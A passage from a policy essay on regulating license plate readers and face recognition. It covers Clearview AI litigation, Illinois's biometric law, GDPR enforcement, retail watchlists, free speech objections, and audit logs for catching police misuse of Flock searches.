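Staging slows investigations and can keep police from finding witnesses. Police sometimes want the whole list because an uninvolved driver may have seen something, and a filter designed to find suspects will leave that driver out. A judge could allow a separate request for witnesses, limited to a few minutes, and bar police from using the plates for anything else.

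Staging may also fail to satisfy the courts. The Mississippi judge who ruled on tower dumps treated them as unconstitutional general warrants, and software that looks for an overlap still has to search every driver's record. The best reply is that a computer intrudes much less if it checks 1,050 readings and shows police only two than if it shows them all. The same reasoning applies to a hot list that deletes every non-hit. Until an appeals court decides, a legislature would be wise to put the area-search rules in a separate section, so that a court can strike them down and leave the rest of the law in force.

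### What would have happened in *Kyle*

Under the four-part scheme, the search in *United States v. Kyle* was a search of one vehicle's history. Deputy Freddie Alaniz looked up a month of the California car's history in Flock, then searched Flock again after stopping the car. Under the scheme, he would not have needed permission if he had only checked whether the car was stolen or wanted. He was not investigating a crime at a particular place and time, so neither a single-camera check nor an area search would have been justified.

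The officer could not have met any of the standards. On the account most favourable to him, he had seen the driver change lanes without signalling. That is a reason to stop a car, but not to suspect a crime that the car's movements in other states would help prove. There was no emergency, and no ongoing investigation to which the readings could be relevant.

The choice of what triggers the warrant requirement would have mattered more. A rule covering every search of stored data would have stopped him completely, and so would a rule triggered by combining sightings from several places. Colorado's 72-hour version would have let him search the last three days without a warrant, which at the average rate would have given him about five sightings. Those might have been enough to show that the car had come from another state, and that could have prompted some of the questions he asked Melisa Kyle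 at the roadside.

Under a warrant rule, the officer probably would not have found the methamphetamine. He might have noticed something else during an ordinary traffic stop, but the Flock records were his main reason for searching the car. Supporters of the rule should openly accept this drawback. It has to be weighed against the intrusion on drivers with out-of-state plates who were carrying nothing illegal but whose movements officers have looked up in the same way. These drivers do not appear in court records because police had no reason to charge them.

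## Extending the rules to private cameras and face search engines

A warrant rule would have stopped the Oklahoma deputy from looking up Melisa Kyle's past movements, but a private investigator could still have paid for a similar search. Digital Recognition Network, a subsidiary of Motorola Solutions, collects license plate readings mainly from cameras on repossession agents' cars and sells access to lenders, insurers and investigators. By 2024 it had more than 15 billion readings. A law that binds only the police does not limit how long such a company keeps its records or what its customers do with them.

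Police routinely get video from doorbell camera owners, or from the companies that store it, and can then run face recognition on it, as Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* points out. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, wants limits on police face searches to cover this footage too. That would stop police from using private cameras to avoid the rules, but much of the harm never involves the police. A landlord can record who visits a tenant, and a violent man can use a face search engine to look for a former partner who has moved and changed her name. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including one who had come to a Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop.

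### Search engines for faces

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and converts the faces into templates. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on a lawsuit against the company. The database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. Clearview needs no cameras of its own, because a customer can search with one clear frame from anyone's camera.

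Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. Clearview now serves only government agencies and their contractors. PimEyes, a rival, sells face searches to the public. It presents the service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, but a customer can just as easily upload a photograph of someone else.

### Consent before a face template

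The best-known American law on private face recognition is Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008). Before private companies or individuals collect a scan of someone's face geometry, they must tell that person in writing what they are collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. They may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent. They must also set a schedule for destroying the data when the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first.

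Consent is much harder to get from strangers than from willing customers. A gym can ask its members to sign a form before it uses face recognition to let them in. A shop that checks everyone who walks in against a list of known thieves cannot get signatures first, and the thieves would refuse to sign. Clearview could not ask the people in its 60 billion photographs for consent. BIPA therefore works in practice as a ban on identifying strangers by their faces.

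The act does not cover photographs or physical descriptions, so a shop may film its customers and search the video for a red jacket. It also exempts many financial institutions, as well as contractors working for a state agency or local government. Clearview can rely on the contractor exemption when it works for a city's police.

People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain, whose staff used their fingerprints to see their pay slips, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago applied that limit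 to cases that were pending when the limit passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

Suppose a chain negligently scans 10,000 customers without consent on each of 20 visits. Its maximum liability would have been $200 million (10,000 × 20 × $1,000) under the old rule and is $10 million (10,000 × $1,000) under the new one. The lower figure is easier to defend as proportionate. But after the first unlawful scan of a customer, further scans of her add nothing to the damages, so the chain has no reason to stop scanning her unless a court issues an injunction ordering it to.

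Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has changed what companies sell. Google does not offer face recognition on its Nest home cameras in Illinois, and Amazon left the state out when it introduced a similar feature for Ring doorbells in 2025. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA claim over its photo-tagging software, and Google, TikTok and Snap paid between $35 million and $100 million each.

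The results against Clearview are more mixed. In 2022 it settled the ACLU's lawsuit under BIPA and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the act. One state's law thus largely closed the private market for Clearview's searches. But the company kept its database, and Illinois residents who want to leave it have to opt out.

In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million in early 2024. Split among 100 million people, that would have averaged about 52 cents each before lawyers' fees. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The Seventh Circuit threw out the deal on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated for that last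 group alone. It also called that group's main claim speculative, since Clearview had copied photographs that anyone could see, which leaves people in states without a biometric law very little to bargain with.

### Data protection law and the pursuit of Clearview

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, including number plates. Its stricter rule for biometric data, in Article 9, forbids processing them to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A regulator can investigate a company without waiting for a lawsuit, order it to delete data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

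European regulators have found that Clearview broke these rules. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview and PimEyes, concludes that the case is a test of European enforcement and that the test is not going well.

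Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its courts have examined most closely how far the regulation reaches. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million and served an enforcement notice. A tribunal cancelled both in 2023, ruling that Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the regulation did not cover.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the exclusion for state activities did not extend to a private company merely because it served foreign governments. The law applies to a foreign company if its work is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The tribunal held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring if someone may later use the data to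 profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law would also apply to Clearview if only its clients did the monitoring, because its work would still be related to theirs.

This reading matters for other face search engines, which typically search only when a customer asks and do not track anyone themselves. Privacy International, a campaign group that took part in the case, welcomed the ruling in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* for preventing companies from sheltering behind their government clients. But the ruling settled only that the regulator had the power to act. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

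Clearview then appealed the question of reach to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court has apparently not yet ruled, more than four years after the fine.

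Regulators can enforce the law more easily against the local customers of foreign face search engines than against the engines' operators. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. A statute aimed at foreign search engines should therefore also forbid local businesses and agencies to use them.

### Banning the database itself

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Scraping means copying material automatically and in bulk. The ban has no exception for law enforcement. It took effect on February 2, 2025, together with the restrictions on police use of live face recognition.

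This rule is simpler than data protection law because a regulator does not have to consider consent or a company's reasons. It also stops the harm before anyone has searched for a particular person. Because the rule covers only "untargeted" collection, an investigator can still collect pictures of one named suspect. It may also not cover a company that claims to target a category of people, such as everyone who posted from a demonstration.

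The verbs "create or expand" leave another gap. A company that stopped scraping today could argue that selling searches of its old database does neither, and a regulator would have to rely on the GDPR instead. A legislature copying the ban could add "or offer searches of", but it would still have trouble collecting fines from a company abroad.

China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security issued detailed rules for face recognition in March 2025, which took effect that June. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for using it, and must first assess the effect on people's privacy. If they rely on consent, they must get it separately from agreement to other terms and let people withdraw it. They cannot make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. Organisations that store the faces of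 at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

In public places, Chinese organisations may install face recognition equipment only where public security requires it, and they must put up signs. They may not install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. The requirement to offer an alternative to face recognition is the most useful part for other countries, because a tenant can't freely refuse consent if the landlord offers no other way into the building. But the rules do little to restrain the state. Public security is the main permitted reason for watching people in public, and the police ministry helped write the rules.

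### Shops with watchlists

Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings compared the faces of people entering 62 stores with a database of individuals it considered high-risk, and almost immediately deleted the faces that did not match. The privacy commissioner found in 2024 that this was unlawful. On February 4, 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central part of her decision. According to the law firm Gadens, Bunnings was allowed to scan customers without asking them first because it could document a pattern of violence, threats and serious theft at its stores.

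The tribunal still agreed with the commissioner that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, as the OAIC, the regulator's office, emphasised. Critics worry more about the part of the case that Bunnings won. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, warns that the technology could now spread to shops and other privately owned spaces across Australia. The ruling is narrower than that, because it concerns "the limited purpose of combating very significant retail crime" (quoted in Smith, *Bunnings wins appeal over use of facial recognition technology*). But plenty of large chains could produce similar evidence of violence and theft, so the limit may exclude few of them.

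American retailers also want to be allowed to use such systems. The National Retail Federation's *Balancing privacy and AI legislation with retail safety technology* (2026) argues that strict consent rules could keep shops from spotting a known violent offender or finding an abducted child. It is right that consent rules could do this, but it gives no figures on how much crime the technology prevents.

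In 2024 a New Zealand supermarket group used face recognition in 25 stores for six months and compared them with similar stores that did not have it. An independent evaluation estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%. The cameras made about 226 million scans, which produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. The benefit is worth having, particularly for staff whom the same customer has attacked before. But it comes from one short trial that the country's privacy commissioner supervised closely, with staff who knew that others were checking their work.

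Without that supervision, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores until 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Acting on these matches, staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case stopped an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security purposes for five years.

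Shop watchlists can also include people who have done nothing wrong. In 2025 two branches of the British discount chain Home Bargains ejected a Manchester businesswoman because a store had wrongly accused her of stealing toilet paper worth about £10. Facewatch, a company that runs watchlists for several retailers, had circulated her picture. A customer wrongly accused by a single shop can go elsewhere, but if shops share a watchlist, others across the city may eject her too.

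A legislature that accepts the retailers' case could permit watchlists only for people linked to documented violence or serious theft. It could require shops to immediately delete scans that match no one on the list, have a trained employee compare the faces when there is a match, tell people they have been listed, and remove them after a fixed period. A ban on sharing lists between companies would stop one company's errors from spreading to others. It would also help thieves who move from one chain to the next, so some legislators may prefer to allow sharing after an independent check of the evidence.

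### Entry lanes for willing customers

A venue that checks visitors against their own ticket pictures raises fewer problems, because it can let them choose whether to use face recognition. In April 2026 Disneyland in California expanded face recognition at its entrances to speed up re-entry and prevent fraud. Gioino (2026) reports that guests can use other lanes, where an employee checks their tickets by hand. Dodger Stadium and the Intuit Dome, both in the Los Angeles area, also let visitors enter using face recognition.

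Summer Christine Duffield, who had visited with her children, sued Disney on May 15 in a proposed class action seeking at least $5 million. She argues in her complaint that families may not notice the scanning and are left to find another lane themselves, according to Law Commentary's *Disney Faces Class Action Over Facial Recognition Use at California Theme Parks*. She wants visitors to opt in by written consent, as in Illinois. Disney says her claims have no merit (AllEars, 2026).

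Disney's policy is to delete face recognition data within 30 days unless it needs them for legal or fraud-prevention reasons. According to Mediaweek, the complaint alleges that this "simply cannot be true", because Disney compares each guest with a picture from when the guest first bought a ticket or pass. Disney could do both if it keeps the photograph, deletes the face template computed from it and makes a new template at the next visit. A statute should state whether a deletion deadline covers the source photograph as well as the template.

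Disney could easily get the written release that Illinois requires, since most guests buy their tickets online and could sign there. A parent could sign for a child. Portland's ban on face recognition by businesses has no general exception for customers who agree, so it would rule out face recognition lanes. A ban seems unnecessary where another lane is open and about as fast. But if the ordinary queue takes an hour longer, few parents with small children will feel free to refuse face recognition.

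### Doorbells and camera glasses

Home cameras and glasses that recognise the owner's friends have to scan strangers' faces too, to check whether they match. Virginia residents have sued Google in a proposed class action, alleging that its Nest cameras and doorbells store "faceprints" (face templates) of passers-by without their consent. A second suit claims that the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*.

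Camera glasses create the same problem wherever the wearer goes. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to PimEyes and other online tools, and showed that they could find the names and sometimes the addresses of people they passed. They did not release their software. The glasses only had to send video to a phone, so a rule for the manufacturer's software would not have stopped the students.

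Meta has worked on a built-in version called NameTag. Leaked documents included an option to recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Facebook or Instagram, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026). In June 2026 WIRED found much of the system in an app installed on more than 50 million phones, though Meta had never switched the system on. WIRED's follow-up, *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*, reports that the code compared faces with templates stored on the wearer's phone, and that it cropped, indexed and stored unrecognised faces for later processing.

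Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's first report and called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). It does not appear to have launched the feature since. But the company removed the code because of publicity, not a law, and could restore it in an ordinary update.

Storing the templates on the wearer's phone makes any statute harder to apply, because Meta can say that it never receives them. BIPA partly covers this, since its definition of a "private entity" includes individuals. A wearer who made a template of a stranger in Chicago without written consent could be liable, but few people will sue an individual for $1,000. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity. In 2014 the EU's highest court held that a home camera filming the pavement fell outside a similar exemption, so glasses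 used on a public street may too. A more practical rule would forbid companies to supply consumer devices or apps that identify strangers by face, wherever the matching happens.

Such a rule would deprive blind people of glasses that could tell them who has just entered the room. The law could preserve most of that benefit by allowing the glasses to recognize only people who have agreed to be on the wearer's list, and requiring the device to discard every other face immediately.

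### The free speech objection

In the United States, any of these laws may face a First Amendment challenge as a restriction on speech. Several federal appeals courts have held that people have a right to film police working in public, since a state could otherwise prevent a video's publication by forbidding anyone to make it. The Supreme Court has also made it very hard to punish someone for publishing true information they obtained lawfully.

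Companies rely most on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck down the law six to three. It reasoned that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and objected that Vermont allowed many others to use the same records while singling out marketers and their message.

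Volokh and Bambauer (2020), in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*, applied this kind of argument to Clearview. They argued that the First Amendment protects collecting and analysing information that is already public, and that a state cannot avoid that protection by calling the analysis conduct rather than speech. On their view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The argument has force, because a reporter who recognises a politician in an old photograph is also analysing a public image, and few people think the state could require the politician's written consent.

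The ACLU (2021) replied that BIPA regulates conduct and that faceprints are not publicly available information. A photograph on a website shows what someone looks like, but Clearview has to make the faceprint, the list of numbers that lets a computer find the same face among billions. Similarly, a fingerprint on a glass left in a café isn't available until somebody lifts it, even though the glass is in plain view.

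Two trial courts largely accepted the ACLU's conclusion. In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court refused to dismiss the ACLU's suit against Clearview. She applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny, because BIPA's exemptions did not appear to favour any viewpoint, according to Law Street Media. She found the consent requirement "no greater than necessary" to protect people's control of their biometric data. When Clearview complained that the law hurt its business, she answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal in every state, in a passage EFF quoted.

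In February 2022 a federal judge in the class action treated making and using faceprints as a mixture of speech and conduct. The judge applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, according to internetcases' *Biometric privacy statute does not violate First Amendment*. A law meets this test if it is within the government's power, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. BIPA met it because it protects sensitive data but lets people consent to sharing their own.

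Calling the activity a mixture of speech and conduct is more convincing than calling it pure conduct, because pressing a camera's shutter is also conduct. But both rulings came early in cases that Clearview then moved to settle, and neither binds other courts. The Seventh Circuit did not decide the question in 2026. A legislature should assume the Supreme Court may read *Sorrell* more broadly than these judges did.

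### Limiting identification and sale instead of recording

The laws most likely to survive a court challenge let people take and publish pictures but restrict making a template to identify someone without consent, running a search service for strangers' faces, and selling location histories. BIPA benefited from excluding photographs. A law against filming strangers would be much harder to defend, and would also apply to tourists, news crews and a cyclist recording a dangerous driver.

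| Private use | Illinois's BIPA | GDPR | EU scraping ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search engine built from web photographs | Needs everyone's written consent, unless it is working for state or local government | Unlawful, according to several regulators | Banned |
| Shop watchlist | Unworkable, because strangers cannot consent first | Needs an exception, often in national law | Generally not covered |
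| Optional face lane at a venue | Lawful with a written release | Lawful with explicit consent | Not covered |
| Stored plate readings | Not covered | Covered as ordinary personal data | Not covered |
| Filming a police officer | Not covered | Covered, with protection for journalism | Not covered |

Most American states would need a separate rule for private license plate databases. Arkansas banned most private plate readers in 2013. Two companies, Digital Recognition Network and Vigilant, sued, arguing that photographing plates is speech. Federal courts dismissed the case without ruling on that argument, because the officials the companies sued had no power to enforce the ban.

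A narrower rule would let a garage read plates to charge for parking, and let a lender's agent check passing cars against a list of those due for repossession. Both would have to delete all other readings at once and could not sell stored sightings, so the movements of millions of drivers who owe nothing would no longer be for sale. Lenders would find it harder to recover cars because they could no longer look up where a borrower usually parks.

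A restriction on sale could still be struck down, as Vermont's law, which partly restricted sales, was in *Sorrell*. But the Court suggested that a state would have a stronger case if it allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy law does. Legislators should therefore write a general rule with few exemptions, and should not let favoured industries buy information that others cannot.

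Journalists need an exemption from a rule that requires consent for face searches. Reporters have used face search to identify soldiers suspected of war crimes and men who attacked the US Capitol, and a consent rule would let the suspects refuse. The GDPR requires EU states to reconcile data protection with journalism. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that a Latvian man's filming of officers in a police station and posting of the video on YouTube might count as journalism, although he was not a professional journalist. American legislators could likewise protect the activity of gathering news for the public instead of listing approved employers. The exemption should cover a search for a particular person in a particular story, but not a company that builds a face database of the general public, even if it describes its customers as researchers.

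People who record the police mostly need the law not to restrict recording. Some also want to use face search to name officers who cover their badges or faces. The same search could help an angry stranger find an officer's home, and a general right to run it would allow companies to resume selling searches that identify everyone else. A legislature can meet much of the need to identify officers by requiring them to display a readable number that a complaints body can match to a name.

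## Making the law enforceable

A complaints body can act only when someone complains, and people rarely learn that an officer has searched for them. Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, noticed only that her former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, always seemed to know where she had been. She put up cameras around her home and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for a tracker, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026). The chief eventually told her by text that he had used a Flock camera, and she believed he had looked only once.

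On Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws, she found roughly 600 searches for her plate and her teenage daughter's. A judge had refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the stalking was continuing. She had nowhere obvious to report the chief of police until state agents arrested him in November 2025. He died before a trial.

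### The evidence of misuse

By August 2026 The Washington Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers without authorisation. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. A month later the Post's count was about 70, according to the Californian news site CalMatters. An early count by the Institute for Justice included 14 stalking cases, and its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) includes dozens. The institute's wider tally, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), reached 197 incidents, but this includes wrongful stops and other errors.

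Flock replies that offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Its system was involved in 46 of the Post's 50 cases, or about one user in 3,000. But this fraction includes only officers who were caught, and departments that never check their logs add none to the count. The Institute for Justice found that most of the stalking cases came to light because a victim complained, and only a few through internal investigations.

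Norfolk police officers ran more than 230,000 searches over about two years before any police official opened the logs in May 2025, according to Soyfer and Frommer. The three most common reasons officers entered, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly 75,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification", and another typed "la la la la". The department has discovered two cases of misuse, neither through an audit.

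Since July 2025, Virginia has required officers to record a specific purpose when they search vehicle surveillance data. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) analysed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 agencies from the law's first months. Many entries were still single words or abbreviations, and more than 1,800 were variations on "suspicious" or "suspect". One deputy in Northampton County ran over 500 searches on more than 100 plates for "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff agreed that the entries were too general but said the deputy was investigating drug sales. In a state survey, 20 of 159 agencies reported still sharing their data with police outside Virginia, which the law restricts. The director of the state's police chiefs' association said some agencies were unsure whether Flock had switched the sharing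 off.

A vague reason in a search log does not prove misuse. Norfolk officers searched nearly 900 times for one Mercedes after its driver hit an officer and fled, giving reasons that ranged from "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer) to "123". The hunt was legitimate, but nobody reading the log could have told that all these entries were part of it.

State officials have found violations that police departments had missed or tolerated. When California's auditor examined four agencies in 2020, three had plate-reader policies that omitted some of what state law required, and the fourth, the Los Angeles police, had no such policy, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2026). Since June 2024 the state's attorney general has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known breaches of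 the sharing law and has sued El Cajon. In Illinois, an audit by the secretary of state exposed the immigration searches of Mount Prospect's data.

### Audit logs and case numbers

An audit log records who searched a system, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave. The act passed by the Washington State Legislature requires each entry to include the username, the search terms, the purpose and type of offence, the cameras searched, and a case number or call for service.

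A username identifies an account but not necessarily the person using it. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A law can require a second check at login, such as a code sent to the account holder's phone, although the account holder could still choose to share the code.

Case numbers would have grouped the 900 searches for the Mercedes into one investigation. Auditors can also verify them. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the police logs found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. California's Senate Bill 1013, in its March 2026 version, would have blocked any search without a valid and current case number. Officers sometimes need to search before anyone has opened a case, which is a good reason to accept a call for service, as Washington does.

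Norfolk now requires a case or call number, but the city's representative testified that nobody verifies the numbers because it would be "entirely too time consuming". Checking every number probably would be, but checking a random sample takes much less work.

### How many searches an auditor has to read

If a share p of searches is improper and an auditor reads n searches chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one improper search is:

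1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 search in 200 is improper. A random sample of 100 searches will include at least one improper search 39% of the time, and a sample of 600 will about 95% of the time. At ten minutes each, reviewing 600 searches takes 100 hours, a small part of one employee's year.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search they review. If the auditor recognises only a share q of these searches, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

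| Searches reviewed | Auditor recognises all improper searches | Auditor recognises one in five | Auditor recognises none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 0% |
| 600 | 95% | 45% | 0% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0% |

Auditing a sample of searches won't expose a plausible false reason, because the log contains only what the officer typed. According to a criminal complaint, a Wisconsin officer admitted labelling his searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct.

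The auditor can do better by opening the case file and checking whether the case existed when the officer ran the search, whether the officer was working on it, and whether anything in the file connects the car to the case. An invented case number will fail the first check, and a number taken from a colleague's case will usually fail the other two. This takes longer, and some legitimate searches will fail too, because detectives do not write down every lead that comes to nothing. Officers should therefore have a chance to explain before anyone accuses them.

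Some misuse would pass even this check. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that a San Jose officer searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and gave the cousin information about her whereabouts. If the officer had entered her case number, the case would have been real and her car might well have been in the file. Only checking who was working on the case would have exposed him, and an officer assigned to it would have passed that test too.

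Random sampling is also a poor way to catch one officer who repeatedly misuses the system in a large department. An officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. If San Diego's auditors sampled 600 of a year's 140,000 searches, they would have only about an 11% chance of drawing any of 28 such searches. Sorting the log by officer and plate would show all 28 together.

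Reporters exposed officers in Florida and Indiana after noticing unusual patterns in published logs. Since April 2026, Flock has offered a similar automatic check that flags repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. But the check is optional, and a Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that roughly one agency in four had turned it on. A statute could require agencies to use the check. Officers would still find ways around it, such as asking a friend at work to run the search, as a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, did.

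### Outside auditors and public logs

Thirteen states require police to audit plate-reader searches, and Missouri's governor ordered monthly audits in autumn 2026. Most audits are internal, which helps little when the offender is in charge. Bakely's former boyfriend, for example, ran his department. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective who had investigated another officer's misuse of Flock was charged with misconduct for allegedly misusing it himself.

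Washington requires each agency to audit itself once a year and publish the results, but does not require an outside auditor. Senate Bill 1013 would have required California's justice department to audit agencies at random every year if the legislature funded the work. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 9, according to *Automated license plate recognition systems* (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026), but later died in the Assembly. One of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing a similar 2025 bill was that the budget contained no money for the audits.

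Audits need not cost much. Reading 600 searches at each of California's 230 agencies, at ten minutes a search, would take state auditors 23,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. Visiting a random tenth of the agencies each year would take one or two staff, but an agency that expects a visit once a decade may not be much deterred. Opening case files would add to the work under either approach.

Publishing the logs lets residents and reporters do some of the auditing for free. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data. But a fugitive could learn from a log with full plate numbers that police were looking for his car. Washington requires agencies to partly redact identifiers before releasing a log, while the ACLU's bill would make logs public with plates and vehicle details removed. Virginia's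 new law shields from disclosure the logs that had shown how widely data was shared there, according to Ban the Cams' *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025).

Redacting every plate number in a search log protects drivers but hides the pattern that reporters look for. An agency could instead replace each plate with a code that stays the same throughout the log. Readers could then see that one officer had searched for the same car 300 times, but not whose car it was. The code is safer in a search log than in a database of sightings, which reveals more.

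### Telling people about searches

Under the federal wiretap law, a judge must ensure that the people named in an order learn of it within 90 days after it ends, unless there is good cause for delay. Neither Washington's act nor the ACLU's bill requires such notice. A legislature could have a state office write to a car's registered owner 90 days after police search the car's location history. A judge could postpone the letter if it would endanger someone or spoil an investigation. Bakely's former boyfriend searched for her car over about 13 months, so a letter could have reached her while he was still searching.

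Letters cost money to send and can do harm. A man whose wife has fled in the family car might learn from a letter that police had looked for her. Writing to all 350 drivers in an area search would also worry many people about a single reading of their plates. Notice is therefore easiest to justify for searches of one vehicle's history.

The ACLU's bill lets owners ask for data about their own vehicle instead. The request must include a sworn statement, and everyone who owns the car or drives it for more than a tenth of its trips must sign. Nobody may apply if one of these people is under a protection order involving another. These conditions stop a violent man from using the law to follow his wife in a shared car, but they also prevent a woman who owns a car jointly with a police officer from finding out whether he has tracked her unless he signs. The bill could avoid this problem by letting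 any owner, acting alone, see who searched for the car and when, but not the sightings themselves.

### Keeping unlawful evidence out of court

A state that wants judges to exclude evidence obtained in breach of its camera law should write that into the law. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that breaking a state's law on arrests did not by itself make a search unconstitutional. The Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025) held that an officer needed no warrant to search Norfolk's Flock database. Judges who take that view of the Constitution can exclude the evidence only if the statute provides for it.

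Washington excludes information obtained from a "knowing violation" of section 3, which covers permitted purposes, protected places, registration and the checks before a traffic stop. Breaking the retention limit in section 4 or the sharing rules in section 5 does not by itself trigger exclusion. If police identify a burglar from a reading that the city should have deleted a month earlier, prosecutors can apparently use it. They can also use a supermarket's readings that a detective took without the warrant section 5 requires.

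The ACLU's bill excludes plate data, and any evidence derived from them, if their collection or disclosure broke any part of the act, even if the officer didn't know it. It is unclear whether "collection or disclosure" covers lawfully collected data that an officer searches for an unlawful reason, or readings kept too long. A court might treat showing such data at trial as an unlawful disclosure, but adding "retention or search" to the bill's wording would settle the question.

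The bill also lets criminal defendants use unlawfully obtained data that helps clear them. Washington's act has no such exception, so a defendant could be barred from using alibi evidence because the police knowingly broke the law to find it. The act lets a victim use the information in a suit for damages "under section 10", but section 10 creates the criminal penalty and section 11 covers lawsuits. A court will probably treat this as a drafting error.

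The argument for excluding evidence only when police knowingly broke the law is that a murderer should not go free because an officer mistyped a case number. But knowledge is hard to prove, and this standard protects officers who never learn the rules more than those who do. A legislature could instead exclude the evidence unless prosecutors show that the breach was minor and made in good faith. Because the police hold the logs, it is fairer to put this burden on prosecutors than on the defendant. Excluding evidence does not deter people who use these systems for stalking, because they do not plan to use what they find in court.

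### Lawsuits, prosecutions and vendors

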